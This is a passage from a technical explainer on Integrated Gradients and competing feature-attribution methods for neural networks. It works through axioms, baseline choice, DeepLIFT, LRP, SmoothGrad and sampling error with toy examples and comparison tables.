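Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also prove three results that do not assume a path method. One assumes linearity, completeness, affine scale invariance, non-decreasing positivity and proportionality. It repairs a uniqueness claim by Sundararajan and Najmi that had the same flaw as Proposition 2. Another assumes linearity, completeness, the dummy axiom and symmetric monotonicity, which requires a pixel with a larger derivative throughout to get a larger attribution per unit of change (ReLU networks need a slightly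 stronger version). The last assumes that the value of a product of powers is divided among its variables in proportion to their exponents, as in the example with x₁¹⁰⁰, and extends this rule to all analytic functions, those that a power series represents.

IG has been proved unique under several sets of axioms, but each proof needs at least one axiom that users of attribution maps could reasonably reject. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn think a single best attribution method is unlikely to exist.

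Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a post about attributions between a network's layers, gives a different argument for the straight line. One can describe an inner layer's activity in any coordinate system, including one whose first axis points along the activity vector. All other coordinates are then zero, so the first should get all the credit, and the straight line is the only monotone path that guarantees this. The proof sketch relies on the claim that the four standard axioms imply monotone paths. Lundstrom and colleagues had already refuted that claim, so this argument too needs non-decreasing positivity or a similar assumption. The argument is also weaker for input images, where the pixels are the natural coordinates.

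### What the axioms leave open

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics*, separate two choices that Integrated Gradients combines, which path to take and how to divide the credit along it. They prove that if a pixel's credit may depend only on its own derivative and movement along the path, then, under mild conditions, the line integral is the only rule that satisfies completeness, linearity and a few similar axioms. These axioms do not help with the choice of path. Zhang and colleagues choose it with a generative model that transports random noise into images. In the ideal case their paths are also straight, but each starts from a different point that depends on the image.

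The choice of baseline is the larger gap, because every axiom takes the baseline as given and IG satisfies them all for any baseline. In the two-pixel network, the image (1, 1) with baseline (2, 2) gets attributions of (0, 0) because F is constant along the line. Completeness holds, since the score is 1 at both ends, but the attribution map is blank. Apollo Research concede that they have no principled way to pick a baseline.

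The proof of completeness also applies to part of the line, where it shows that the gradients between positions a and b contribute g(b) − g(a) to the sum of the attributions. GoogLeNet's dimming curves mostly level off at about α = 0.2, so nearly the whole sum comes from very dark pictures. This raises a doubt about using the line, because no axiom requires the network to handle very dark pictures as it handles pictures of normal brightness.

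A commenter on the Apollo Research post raised a related objection. They saw no reason to care about the derivative at the baseline and doubted that completeness is worth having. The reply was that scores without some such constraint on their total would hardly count as attributions. Completeness fixes the total, but every path between the same two images gives the same total.

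## Other methods for flat gradients compared with the path average

Instead of averaging gradients along a line, other methods change the rules of the backward pass, replace the derivatives inside the network with finite differences, or average the gradient over noisy copies of the image. Most of them need less computation than IG. The toy function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) is a useful first test for all of them. It is flat at x = 2, but its attribution there relative to x = 0 should be 1.

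### Gradient times input as one-sample IG

Software approximates the integral in IG with a sum over m interpolated images. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* uses

(x_i − x′_i) × (1/m) × Σ_k ∂F/∂x_i (x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)),

where k runs from 1 to m. If m = 1, the only sample lies at k/m = 1, which is the image itself. If the baseline is also zero, the factor in front is x_i and the formula becomes gradient times input. Cui and Fan (2026), in *Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE*, point out this link in a study of explanation methods for transformers. Gradient times input therefore does nothing about saturation.

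The link holds only when the sample is at the end of the line. In the two-pixel network of the previous section, a single sample halfway along the line gives attributions of 1 and 0.5, which add up to 1.5, although the score rises by only 1.

Gradient times input can also produce attributions that are far too large. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* gives the example of ReLU(x − 10). Just above x = 10, the output is barely positive but the slope is already 1, so x gets an attribution of slightly more than 10, compared with 0 just below x = 10. IG with a zero baseline gives x an attribution equal to the output, because the slope is 1 only on the part of the line above x = 10.

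### Changing the backward pass

Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus introduced deconvolution in 2013 to show which input pattern activates a given unit. Guided backpropagation followed in 2014. Both methods change the rule for passing a signal backward through a ReLU. Ordinary backpropagation passes the signal on if the ReLU's input was positive in the forward pass. Deconvolution ignores that input and passes the signal on if the signal itself is positive. Guided backpropagation requires both to be positive.

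In the toy function, the signal that reaches the ReLU is −1, because the function subtracts the ReLU's output. Both methods block this signal, so they return 0 at x = 2 and also at x = 0.5, where the plain gradient is 1.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* attributes such failures to both methods passing a signal back only through ReLUs that are active for the image. This is true of guided backpropagation, but deconvolution also lets a positive signal through an inactive unit. Deconvolution still doesn't fix the problem, because it never measures what would happen if the unit switched on. In a network with only weighted sums and ReLUs, deconvolution's backward pass doesn't depend on the image, so every image gets the same map. The map depends on the image only through max-pooling layers, where the method records which positions held the maximum. Wang and colleagues note that deconvolution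 works poorly without these layers, which is why guided backpropagation was developed.

Blocking negative signals also hides pixels that lower the score. The network

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

falls from 2 to 0 as x₂ rises from 0 to 2 with x₁ fixed at 3. Both methods give x₂ zero attribution throughout.

Their results also depend on how the function is written. The toy function equals x − ReLU(x − 1) for every x. In this form, the direct path from x carries a signal of 1 and the ReLU blocks the signal on the other path, so both methods return 1 everywhere instead of 0.

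A later method, PatternAttribution, changes the weights in the backward pass instead of the ReLU rule. It scales down weights that mainly serve to cancel noise in the data. *Pattern-Guided Integrated Gradients* (Schwarzenberg and Castle, 2020) tested it on the toy function with z = x₁ − x₂ as the input, where x₁ contains a signal plus noise and x₂ contains the same noise alone. PatternAttribution gave x₂ almost no credit, but it also gave x₁ zero on the flat stretch. IG gave x₁ credit there, but also gave x₂ a sizable share. That share is an error if attributions should show which inputs contain information about the correct answer, but not if they should show which inputs the network uses, since it uses x₂ to subtract the noise. Averaging PatternAttribution's altered gradients along IG's line gave credit to x₁ and almost none to x₂, so a changed backward pass can be combined with a path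 average.

### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT runs the network on both the baseline and the image and records each unit's value both times. At a ReLU, its Rescale rule replaces the derivative with the change in the unit's output divided by the change in its input. For weighted sums, it uses the weights unchanged. A single backward pass combines these ratios and weights as backpropagation combines derivatives, and multiplying the result by each pixel's change from the baseline gives the attributions.

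In the toy function, the ReLU's input falls from 1 to −1 as x goes from 0 to 2, and its output falls from 1 to 0. The ratio of the output change to the input change is 1/2, while the derivative at the image is 0. The two minus signs in the function cancel, so x gets an attribution of 2 × 1/2 = 1, the same as under IG.

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, explain why DeepLIFT and IG often agree. For each ReLU, DeepLIFT uses the average slope between the ReLU's baseline input and its image input. If a network has only one layer of ReLUs, each ReLU's input changes at a constant rate along the straight line, so the two methods give the same result. In deeper networks the results can differ, because IG multiplies the slopes of successive layers at each position and then averages the products,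 while DeepLIFT averages each slope separately and then multiplies the averages.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* traces the difference to the chain rule, which holds for derivatives but not in general for finite differences. The paper's inequality is misleading, though. It compares Δf/Δg with (Δf/Δh) × (Δh/Δg) for a chain with one unit per layer, where the two are equal because Δh cancels. The rule fails when several branches meet in one unit and their changes partly offset each other.

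### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), from 2015, is a family of rules that pass the output score itself back through the network. Each unit divides the score it receives, called its relevance, among its inputs in proportion to each input's weight times its activation, which is what that input contributed to the unit's value. The basic version is the ε-rule, named after a small number in the denominator that prevents division by zero.

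In ReLU networks, the ε-rule of LRP does not solve saturation, although LRP is often listed among the solutions, for example in *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017). Shrikumar and colleagues proved that the rule reduces to gradient times input if each layer's biases also take their share of the relevance. When relevance is traced through two layers, the activation of the unit between them appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so it cancels. This leaves the pixel value times the weights along the active paths, which is gradient times input. An inactive ReLU contributes nothing to the next layer and gets no relevance, so x gets 0 on the toy function.

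With other non-linear functions, the ε-rule can avoid the near-zero gradients where the function is flat. Ancona and colleagues show that it replaces the derivative with the ratio of a unit's output to its input. For tanh at an input of 3, the derivative is about 0.01 but the ratio is about 0.33. With the sigmoid, the ratio becomes very large near an input of 0, because the output there is about 0.5. At an input of 0.01, the ratio is about 50, and Ancona and colleagues found that attributions then concentrate on a few pixels.

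### Two networks that compute the same function

To show that DeepLIFT and LRP depend on the implementation, *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* compares the network f above with

g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)).

The only difference is that f subtracts 1 after the first ReLU and g subtracts it before. This doesn't affect the output when x₁ is at least 1, and both networks output 0 when x₁ is below 1, so they agree for every input. Both output 1 at (3, 1) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0).

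On the straight line the pixels are 3α and α. Both networks output 0 up to α = 1/2 and 2α − 1 after that, so the gradient is (0, 0) on the first half of the line and (1, −1) on the second. The average gradient is (1/2, −1/2), and IG gives attributions of (1.5, −0.5) for both networks.

In f, the input to the last ReLU goes from −1 to 1 and its output from 0 to 1, so DeepLIFT uses a ratio of 1/2 and also gives (1.5, −0.5). In g, the input to the ReLU on x₁ − 1 goes from −1 to 2 and its output from 0 to 2, so the ratio is 2/3. The input and output of the last ReLU both go from 0 to 1, so its ratio is 1. The first pixel therefore gets 3 × 2/3 × 1 = 2, and the second gets −1.

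The error in g comes from the ratio at the last ReLU. Along the line, that unit's input first falls to −1/3 and becomes positive only at α = 1/2, so the unit is off for the first half. The input's values at the two ends, 0 and 1, don't show this dip.

| Method | Attributions for f | Attributions for g |
|---|---|---|
| IG | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale) | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |
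| LRP, constants take no share | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |
| LRP, constants take a share | (3, −1) | (3, −1) |
| Gradient times input | (3, −1) | (3, −1) |

LRP fails whether or not it assigns relevance to the subtracted 1. If it does, the attributions are the same for networks f and g but add up to 2 instead of 1. If it doesn't, they add up to 1 but differ between the two networks.

Larger networks can show much bigger differences. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) describes a modified VGG19, a standard image classifier, in a set-up where some regions of the image have no connection to the output. Two added units collect activations from those regions with opposite signs and cancel in the next layer, so the output stays the same. But under the z⁺ rule, a version of LRP that follows only positive contributions, nearly all the attribution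 moves to the disconnected regions.

Newer rules for transformers have the same weakness. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) examines a rule that splits relevance equally between the two factors of a product. For x₁ × x₂ × x₃ at (2, 3, 4), the output is 24. The rule gives attributions of 6, 6 and 12 if the product is computed as (x₁x₂)x₃, but 12, 6 and 6 if it is computed as x₁(x₂x₃). IG with a zero baseline gives each input 8 in both cases. You, Zeng and colleagues also trained small attention networks on handwritten digits, and the rule's attributions again differed between the two orders of multiplication.

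*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* argues that an explanation should not depend on which of two equivalent sets of weights training settles on. For someone explaining one fixed network, a more practical concern may be that engineers routinely merge normalisation layers into neighbouring layers to speed up a network. You et al. cite earlier work in which LRP's lack of invariance appeared at normalisation layers.

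### The case for a single backward pass

DeepLIFT needs one backward pass for each image, plus a forward pass on the baseline, whose results can be reused for all images. IG typically needs 20 to 300 gradient computations per image. If the two methods produce nearly the same maps, the lower computation is a good reason to use DeepLIFT, particularly for large image collections.

Ancona and colleagues tested how close the methods are on handwritten digits, small colour photographs, ImageNet and film reviews. They set random groups of inputs of different sizes to zero and compared the drop in output with the sum of each group's attributions. They report a very high correlation between IG and DeepLIFT and call DeepLIFT a good and faster approximation, especially in simple models. Their plots support this conclusion only indirectly, because they compare each method's attributions with the effect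 of removing inputs rather than with another method's attributions.

The approximation failed in a language network whose units multiply each other's outputs. Ancona and colleagues give the example ReLU(x₁ − 1) × ReLU(x₂). At (3, 1) the output is 2, but the Rescale rule, combined with ordinary derivatives for the product, assigns 2 to each input, for a total of 4. IG assigns 4/3 to x₁ and 2/3 to x₂, which add up to the output. The first DeepLIFT paper, by Shrikumar and colleagues, included a separate rule for products that also gives the correct total, assigning 1 to each input in this example. Ordinary convolutional classifiers contain no such products, but transformers do. Max-pooling is a more common difficulty in image networks, and DeepLIFT's developers listed how best to handle it as an open question.

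The DeepLIFT paper also objects to how IG divides credit between inputs. For min(x₁, x₂), IG gives all the credit to the smaller input, and so does DeepLIFT's Rescale rule. DeepLIFT's second rule, RevealCancel, treats positive and negative changes at each unit separately and averages over the two orders in which they could happen. It gives each input half the credit, as Shapley-Shubik does, but still needs only one backward pass.

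Some networks may not need any of these remedies. In the DeepLIFT paper's tests on handwritten digits, IG did about as well as gradient times input, which the paper takes as a sign that saturation is rare on that task.

### SmoothGrad

SmoothGrad makes n copies of the image, adds random noise to each, and averages their plain gradients. Smilkov and colleagues designed it for gradients that fluctuate, not for flat ones. They found that the derivatives for a single pixel changed considerably as they altered an image so slightly that people could not see the difference and the network still labelled it correctly. Averaging over nearby images evens out these fluctuations. They recommend noise with a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little improvement beyond 50 copies.

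Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2024) show in *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* that the average gradient over noisy copies of an image converges to the gradient of a blurred score. The blurred score at each image is the original score averaged over the noise. The width of the noise determines this limit, and extra copies only bring the result closer to it. If the noise is too narrow to reach past a flat region, more copies will not help.

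For the toy function at x = 2, a noisy copy has a gradient of 1 only if the noise is below −1. This happens in about three in ten million copies when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, in 2.3% when it is 0.5, and in 16% when it is 1. The smoothed gradient is therefore 0.023 for a standard deviation of 0.5 and 0.16 for 1, compared with IG's average gradient of 0.5.

Reaching the steep part of the dimming curve by adding noise is even harder in a photograph, because the noise is independent at each pixel and mostly cancels in an average over many pixels. Noise of 0.2 per pixel shifts the average brightness of 10,000 pixels by only about 0.002. The noisy copies are therefore about as bright as the original, but GoogLeNet's scores mostly rise below a fifth of full brightness.

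Noise can still move an image out of the flat region in another direction, by covering up textures that the network relies on. If the softmax score of a noisy copy falls from 0.9999 to 0.9, the factor p(1 − p) grows about 900-fold, and a few such copies can dominate the average. SmoothGrad therefore does little to help with saturation unless the noise lowers the network's score.

Wider noise also pushes more pixels outside the valid range. On a scale from 0 to 1, a pixel at 0.95 exceeds the maximum in about 40% of noisy copies when the standard deviation is 0.2. *AdaptGrad* (2024) identifies these out-of-range values as a source of additional noise in the map and puts the proportion of this noise as high as 12.6%. IG with a black baseline avoids this problem because every image on its line stays within the valid range.

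SmoothGrad does not satisfy completeness, even if its average derivative is multiplied by the pixel value. For the toy function with noise of standard deviation 1, the product is 2 × 0.16 = 0.32, but completeness requires 1. The proof of completeness needs a path from the baseline to the image, whereas SmoothGrad averages over noisy copies of the image.

Smilkov and colleagues also combined the two methods by averaging the IG maps of many noisy copies, which they found made the maps look more coherent. Each map adds up to its noisy copy's score minus the baseline score, so the averaged map adds up to the mean score of the copies minus the baseline score. If the noise lowers the network's confidence, that total is smaller than the one for the original image. The combined method also computes a gradient for every sample of every copy, so 50 copies with 50 samples each take 2,500 gradient computations.

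### The methods side by side

In the table, one pass means a forward and a backward run of the network.

| Method | Where it takes gradients | Baseline | Completeness | Implementation invariance | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | At the image | Zero, implicitly | No | Yes | 1 |
| Deconvolution | At the image, with altered ReLU rule | None | No | No | 1 |
| Guided backpropagation | At the image, with altered ReLU rule | None | No | No | 1 |
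| LRP | Relevance rules at the image | None | Not in general | Not in general | 1 |
| DeepLIFT | Finite differences between baseline and image | Needed | Yes, with a suitable rule for products | No | 1, plus a forward run on the baseline |
| SmoothGrad | At n noisy copies | None | No | Yes | n, about 50 |
| IG | At m points on the line | Needed | Yes, in the limit of large m | Yes | m, usually 20 to 300 |
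| SmoothGrad with IG | At m points on each of n lines | Needed | Only for the mean score of the noisy copies | Yes | n × m |

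## The zero image as starting point

An IG map divides the difference between the classifier's scores for the picture and the baseline among the pixels, so it depends on the baseline as much as on the picture. Sarpong and Commey describe the baseline as the answer to the question "Compared to what?" The Google researchers used a black image as the baseline. Many programs use an array of zeros, which represents a grey image for most classifiers.

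### The case for black

People usually judge a cause by imagining the situation without it, and *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* uses a baseline for this reason. A classifier cannot run on a picture with missing pixels, so another image has to represent their absence. The paper recommends one with a class score near zero. By completeness, the attributions then add up to nearly the picture's whole score, and the user can read them as shares of that score without mentioning the baseline.

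Besides having a low score, the baseline should convey "a complete absence of signal", according to the paper. A photograph of a microscope with a tiny, carefully designed change can score zero for "elephant". If this photograph were the baseline for a picture of an elephant, the map would contain traces of the microscope, because each attribution depends on the pixel's change from the baseline.

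Black meets this requirement because it shows no objects. It is also a valid input, since a camera produces a black picture when its lens cap is on. Random noise contains no objects either, and "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" includes it as a candidate, but suggests that black may show edges more cleanly. The cleaner edges probably come in part from the factor in front of the integral. With a black baseline, this factor is the pixel's own value, so the map picks up outlines from the photograph whether or not the network uses them.

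The rule about near-zero scores makes sense only for softmax scores, because a logit of zero has no special meaning. Even with softmax, a black image may not satisfy the rule, since its scores must add up to 1 and some class may get a sizable share. Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, give a similar example from DETR, an object-detection network that returns boxes and class scores even for an all-black image.

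Cui and Fan therefore choose the baseline by looking at the input and accept whatever output the network gives for that baseline. They choose black because it is the implicit reference when we describe a picture, as the road is when we describe a car's speed. They add that models, like people, work from pixel values, whose implicit baseline is 0. But in the numbers a classifier receives, zero often represents a different colour.

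### Black zero and grey zero

Raw pixel values run from 0 to 255, or from 0 to 1 once divided by 255. Most classifiers expect a different scale. A common preparation step subtracts the training set's average value for each colour channel and divides by the standard deviation, so zero represents the average colour. The last row of the table uses the usual ImageNet averages.

| Scale of the input | Value of black | Colour of an all-zero array |
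|---|---|---|
| 0 to 255, or 0 to 1 | 0 | Black |
| −1 to 1 | −1 | Mid-grey |
| ImageNet average subtracted, divided by standard deviation | −2.12 (red), −2.04 (green), −1.80 (blue) | Slightly warm grey |

*Integrated Gradients*, a manual page for the PyTorch library Captum, gives zero as the default baseline for every input value. DEEL's page of the same name, for another library, also lists a default of 0.0. This baseline is black if the network preprocesses the image internally and grey if the user preprocesses it first, so the same photograph and network can produce two different maps. This does not contradict affine scale invariance, which requires the baseline to change scale with the image, because the default stays at zero. *Captum A Unified And Generic Model Interpretability Library For PyTorch* (2021) advises users to choose the baseline carefully, but Captum's default lets them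 run the method without choosing one.

The Keras example *Model interpretability with Integrated Gradients* (Nain, 2020) creates the array of zeros in raw pixel values, interpolates there, and only then converts the images to the network's scale of −1 to 1, so its zero image is black. However, the code takes gradients with respect to the converted values but multiplies them by the change in raw values, which makes every attribution 127.5 times too large. The heatmap looks the same because the display rescales it, but the attributions no longer add up to the change in score.

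A user can check whether a program's zero baseline is black by printing the smallest value in the array passed to the IG function. If that value is negative, zero is not black. A very bright picture may have no negative values even when zero is not black, so converting the baseline back to raw pixel values and displaying it is a safer check. If a library defaults to zero, the user can get black by preprocessing a black image exactly like the photograph and passing the result as the baseline.

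Starting from black or from grey also changes the images along the line. As α grows, the photograph brightens if the line starts from black and gains contrast if it starts from grey. At α = 0.2 on the line from grey, it looks like a scene in thick fog. GoogLeNet's dimming curves apply only to lines that start from black.

### Pixels that match the baseline

If a pixel has the same value in the picture and the baseline, the factor x_i − x′_i is zero, so its attribution is zero too, however large the gradients along the line. Kavak and Wachinger call this "baseline blindness" and show it for a photograph of a dark ski mask. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, found it in a picture of a killer whale that the classifier Inception V4 labelled correctly. With a black baseline, the black parts of the whale do not show up in the attribution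 map.

In some tasks, black pixels hold most of the evidence. The documentation of Alibi, another software library, describes a classifier that decides whether a photograph was taken during the day or at night. Darkness is the main sign of night, but a black baseline gives every black pixel an attribution of zero. In a medical example from Sturmfels and colleagues, a blood sugar level of 0 would be fatal, yet with a baseline of zeros it receives an attribution of zero when the model predicts high risk.

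Nearly black pixels also get little credit. If two pixels have the same average gradient and values of 0.05 and 1, the darker one gets a twentieth of the brighter one's attribution. This happens in each colour channel separately. A pure red pixel has zero green and zero blue, so with a black baseline only its red value can get credit, even if the network relies on the absence of green.

With a black image as the baseline, Integrated Gradients gives black pixels no attribution. Sturmfels and colleagues point out that this follows from the meaning of a baseline. If black stands for missing information, black pixels are missing, and a map should not highlight them. But people who look at a map of a killer whale usually want to know whether its black back affected the classification, and a comparison with black cannot show this.

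Using a curved path does not necessarily help. If no pixel reverses direction along the path, a pixel that starts and ends at the same value never changes and still gets zero attribution. Kavak and Wachinger note that on less restricted curves, such a pixel can leave that value and return to it, so it can receive nonzero attribution. A simpler remedy is to drop the factor x_i − x′_i and show only the average gradient, which Captum offers as an option. The resulting map can highlight black pixels, but it doesn't satisfy completeness.

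### One total, three maps

The function F(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) responds when the first pixel is brighter than the second, as a simple edge detector would. At the image (1, 0), F is 1. At a fraction α of the way along the straight line from any uniform baseline to this image, x₁ − x₂ equals α, so F rises steadily from 0 to 1 and its gradient is (1, −1) along the whole line. The attributions differ between baselines only because the pixels change by different amounts.

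| Baseline | Change in the pixels | Average gradient | Attributions | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, −1) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| White (1, 1) | (0, −1) | (1, −1) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Mid-grey (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, −0.5) | (1, −1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 |

With a black baseline, only the first pixel changes, so it gets all the credit for the contrast. With a white baseline, only the second pixel changes, and its attribution is positive because its gradient and its change are both negative. Completeness doesn't determine which of the three maps to use, because each sums to 1. The rule about near-zero scores doesn't either, because F is 0 at all three baselines.

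A user who wants to know which pixels the function relies on would probably prefer the grey baseline here, because F depends equally on both pixels. But that preference comes from knowing the formula, and nobody knows a trained classifier's formula in this way. *FRInGe* (2026), which presents a variant of IG, notes that different baselines can also give qualitatively different explanations in practice.

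### White, average and blurred baselines

The arguments for a black baseline apply almost equally to a white one, which is also a valid image without objects. A white baseline hides bright pixels instead of dark ones. Sturmfels and colleagues let readers of their online article choose the baseline colour for a photograph, and pixels of the chosen colour drop out of the map. A grey baseline also hides grey pixels, but it gives black and white pixels about equal weight because both are about half the brightness range away from it.

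A dataset mean can be a single average colour or an average image, computed position by position. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) tried a mean baseline on the Lorenz-63 system, three equations whose solutions circle around two lobes. Near the centre of the system, all three variables received little importance, as expected if the values there are close to the mean. According to the paper, naming a baseline helps make the user's question explicit, but a mean state may be a poor choice if it never occurs in reality.

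*Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025), which works with microscope slides of tissue, reports that the dataset mean often leans towards the dominant class. If most slides are healthy, for example, the average slide is mostly healthy rather than neutral. The paper deliberately uses this effect by taking the baseline for a tumour slide from tumour-free slides. The map then shows what separates the two classes, and features common to both should get little credit.

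Sturmfels and colleagues also constructed a baseline that differs from the image at every pixel by at least half the brightness range. They set each value to whichever end of the range is farther from the original value. The result looks like a harsh photographic negative in which the object's shape is still visible, so it does not represent missing information.

Another possible starting point is a blurred copy of the picture, an idea taken from Ruth Fong and Andrea Vedaldi. Blurring removes fine detail but keeps the rough layout and colours. Pixels that resemble their neighbours hardly change, so the map mostly highlights edges and textures. This would not help much with the killer whale, since the middle of a large black patch stays black after blurring.

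### Noise and averages over many baselines

With a random-noise baseline, no single colour is always denied credit. Sturmfels and colleagues tried two kinds, uniform noise over the valid range and Gaussian noise centred on the image. Kavak and Wachinger draw Gaussian noise around mid-grey with a standard deviation of 1, on a scale from −1 to 1, and set values outside that range to the nearest limit. About 16% of the values then land exactly on black and another 16% exactly on white. With one such baseline, a black pixel's red value has about a 16% chance of getting no credit. These blind spots are scattered at random instead of covering the whole object, and they change with each draw.

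The natural remedy is to average the maps from many baselines. Gabriel Erion and colleagues developed this into *expected gradients*:

EG_i = E[(x_i − x′_i) × ∂F/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′))].

E averages over baselines x′ drawn from a chosen distribution and positions α drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. In practice, each sample uses a new baseline and a new position, so the program never computes a full IG map for any one baseline. The method needs more samples than IG with a single fixed baseline. Its attributions add up to F(x) minus the average score of the baselines.

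For the edge detector ReLU(x₁ − x₂), individual noise baselines give very different attributions. The baseline (0.9, 0.2) gives (0.1, 0.2), which adds up to 0.3 because the baseline itself scores 0.7. The baseline (0.2, 0.6) gives about (0.57, 0.43). The average over all uniform noise baselines is (5/12, 5/12), which adds up to 5/6 because a random baseline scores 1/6 on average.

Averaging attributions over several baselines does not always remove the blindness to pixels that match the baseline. In a linear model, a pixel's average attribution is its weight times the difference between its value and the mean baseline value. This is the same as using the mean as a single baseline, so a pixel at the mean still gets zero. In a deep network, the gradient varies with the baseline, so such a pixel can get credit, but how much depends on the network.

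The linear case also reveals a problem with baselines made by adding Gaussian noise to the image. Sturmfels and colleagues show that expected gradients with these baselines looks much like SmoothGrad. But the baselines average to the image itself, so in a linear model every pixel gets an average attribution of zero, while SmoothGrad returns the weights. The attributions add up to how much the noise lowers the score, rather than how much the score rises from an empty image to the actual one. Noise centred on grey avoids this, and Kavak and Wachinger's average over such baselines did best overall in their benchmarks.

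Erion and colleagues drew the baselines from the training images. This avoids having to choose one value to represent a missing pixel, since the pixel could take any value that it takes in real photographs. The total to be divided among the pixels then depends on the mix of classes in the training images. Only about one ImageNet photograph in a thousand shows the target class, so the average baseline score is close to zero. If 90% of the training images belonged to the picture's own class, an accurate and confident classifier would give the baselines an average softmax score of about 0.9 for that class, leaving only about 0.1 to divide.

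*Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) reports that expected gradients also often gives too much importance to irrelevant background. This is plausible because a training photograph used as the baseline has its own background, and replacing it with the background of the image being explained changes many pixels unrelated to the object.

Sturmfels and colleagues reach no conclusion about which baseline is best. The choices differ in the question that a user asks of the classifier:

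| Baseline | Question |
|---|---|
| Black | Which light in this picture raises the score above that of an unlit scene? |
| White | Which dark areas raise the score above that of a blank white picture? |
| Mean colour | Which departures from the average colour raise the score? |
| Blurred copy | Which fine details matter, given the rough layout? |
| Random noise, averaged | Which pixel values matter, compared with arbitrary ones? |
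| Training images, averaged | What sets this picture's score apart from that of a typical picture? |
| Images of another class | What separates this picture from that class? |

### Pictures outside the training data

Gradients are informative only on images where the network behaves sensibly. The line from a black image to the input passes through images much darker than ordinary photographs, and critics of IG argue that a classifier's gradients are unreliable on such images. *Global Counterfactual Directions* (Sobieski and Biecek, 2024) follows an earlier method, MedXGAN, in replacing the black image with a realistic one. For a classifier that separates young faces from old ones, the baseline for a young face could be the same face made to look older. A generative model produces this baseline and a series of realistic faces between it and the original.

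Both ends of the path show a face, so the map can explain why the face counts as young but not why it counts as a face. The formula given for MedXGAN's attributions also multiplies each pixel's average gradient by its total change. That is correct for a straight line in pixel space, but the generated faces generally follow a curve, so the attributions need not add up to the change in score.

Sundararajan and colleagues replied that GoogLeNet should tolerate changes in brightness. They did not check its training set for dark photographs, but their dimming curves support the reply down to about a fifth of full brightness. A network trained with artificial brightness changes should be even better at recognising dimmed pictures.

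Artificial brightness changes in training are usually moderate and seldom produce pictures at a twentieth of normal brightness. IG's attributions come mainly from pictures even darker than that, so the reply that training already includes darkened pictures is weakest for the pictures that matter most.

Sundararajan and colleagues offered a second argument for networks whose inputs have no brightness. A scaled-down input to their molecule classifier contains fractions of atoms and bonds, so it describes no possible molecule. They speculated that scaling still works because it switches on the network's ReLUs one after another, so the gradients along the way cover most of the events that produce the output. This would explain why the line is informative about the network's internal steps, but it does not show that those steps happen the same way for a real input.

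The same objection applies to other baselines. A straight line from noise passes through noisy pictures, and one from another photograph passes through blends of the two photographs. Kavak and Wachinger compared maps computed along generative models' paths from noise to a photograph with maps computed along straight lines between the same endpoints, using 48 combinations of dataset, classifier and quality measure. For a diffusion model, the straight line was significantly better in 33 comparisons and worse in 3. For a second generator, PixelDiT, it was better in 10 and worse in 13. Learned paths therefore brought no consistent gain. This is only indirect evidence about dimmed photographs, because the pictures along a generator's path also contain noise that an ordinary classifier has rarely seen.

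## Replacing the integral by a finite number of samples

For any baseline, IG requires the average gradient over infinitely many images on the line from the baseline to the input. A program can compute gradients for only a few dozen or a few hundred of them, so its output is an estimate of the attribution map. The estimate's accuracy depends on the number of sample images, their positions on the line and the weight each one gets.

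### The sum as an algorithm

The sum in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* is a right-endpoint sum: it cuts the line into m equal stretches and takes the gradient at the right end of each. A program computes it as follows:

1. Set a running total to zero for every pixel.
2. For each k from 1 to m, form the interpolated image x′ + (k/m)(x − x′).
3. Run the network forwards on this image to get the class score, run it backwards to get the derivative for every pixel, and add the derivatives to the totals.
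4. Divide the totals by m.
5. Multiply each pixel's result by its change, x_i − x′_i.

Step 3 takes nearly all the computation. With m samples, the network runs forwards and backwards m times, so a map with 50 samples takes about 50 times as much computation as a plain gradient map.

The samples don't depend on one another, so a graphics processor can process many at once. By default, Captum stacks all the interpolated images into one array and computes their gradients together. This works as long as each image affects only its own score, because the gradient of the summed scores with respect to one image is then the same as if that image were processed alone. Batch normalisation in training mode rescales each image by averages over the whole batch, which makes each score depend on the other images, so the network needs to be in evaluation mode.

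Batching saves time but uses more memory, since the backward pass needs the stored intermediate values of every image in the batch. Captum therefore has an option to split the samples into smaller batches. A tutorial from TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, uses batches of 32, and Nain runs the images one at a time. The batch size doesn't affect the result, apart from rounding.

### Counting samples in the toy function

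The toy function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) makes the error easy to follow. At x = 2 with baseline 0, the correct attribution is 1. The slope of f is 1 for x < 1 and 0 for x ≥ 1, using the usual convention that ReLU has slope 0 at 0. The right-endpoint sum with m samples is therefore 2/m times the number of samples below x = 1.

| Samples (m) | Samples below x = 1 | Attribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
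| 3 | 1 | 0.667 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.8 |
| 50 | 24 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 49 | 0.98 |

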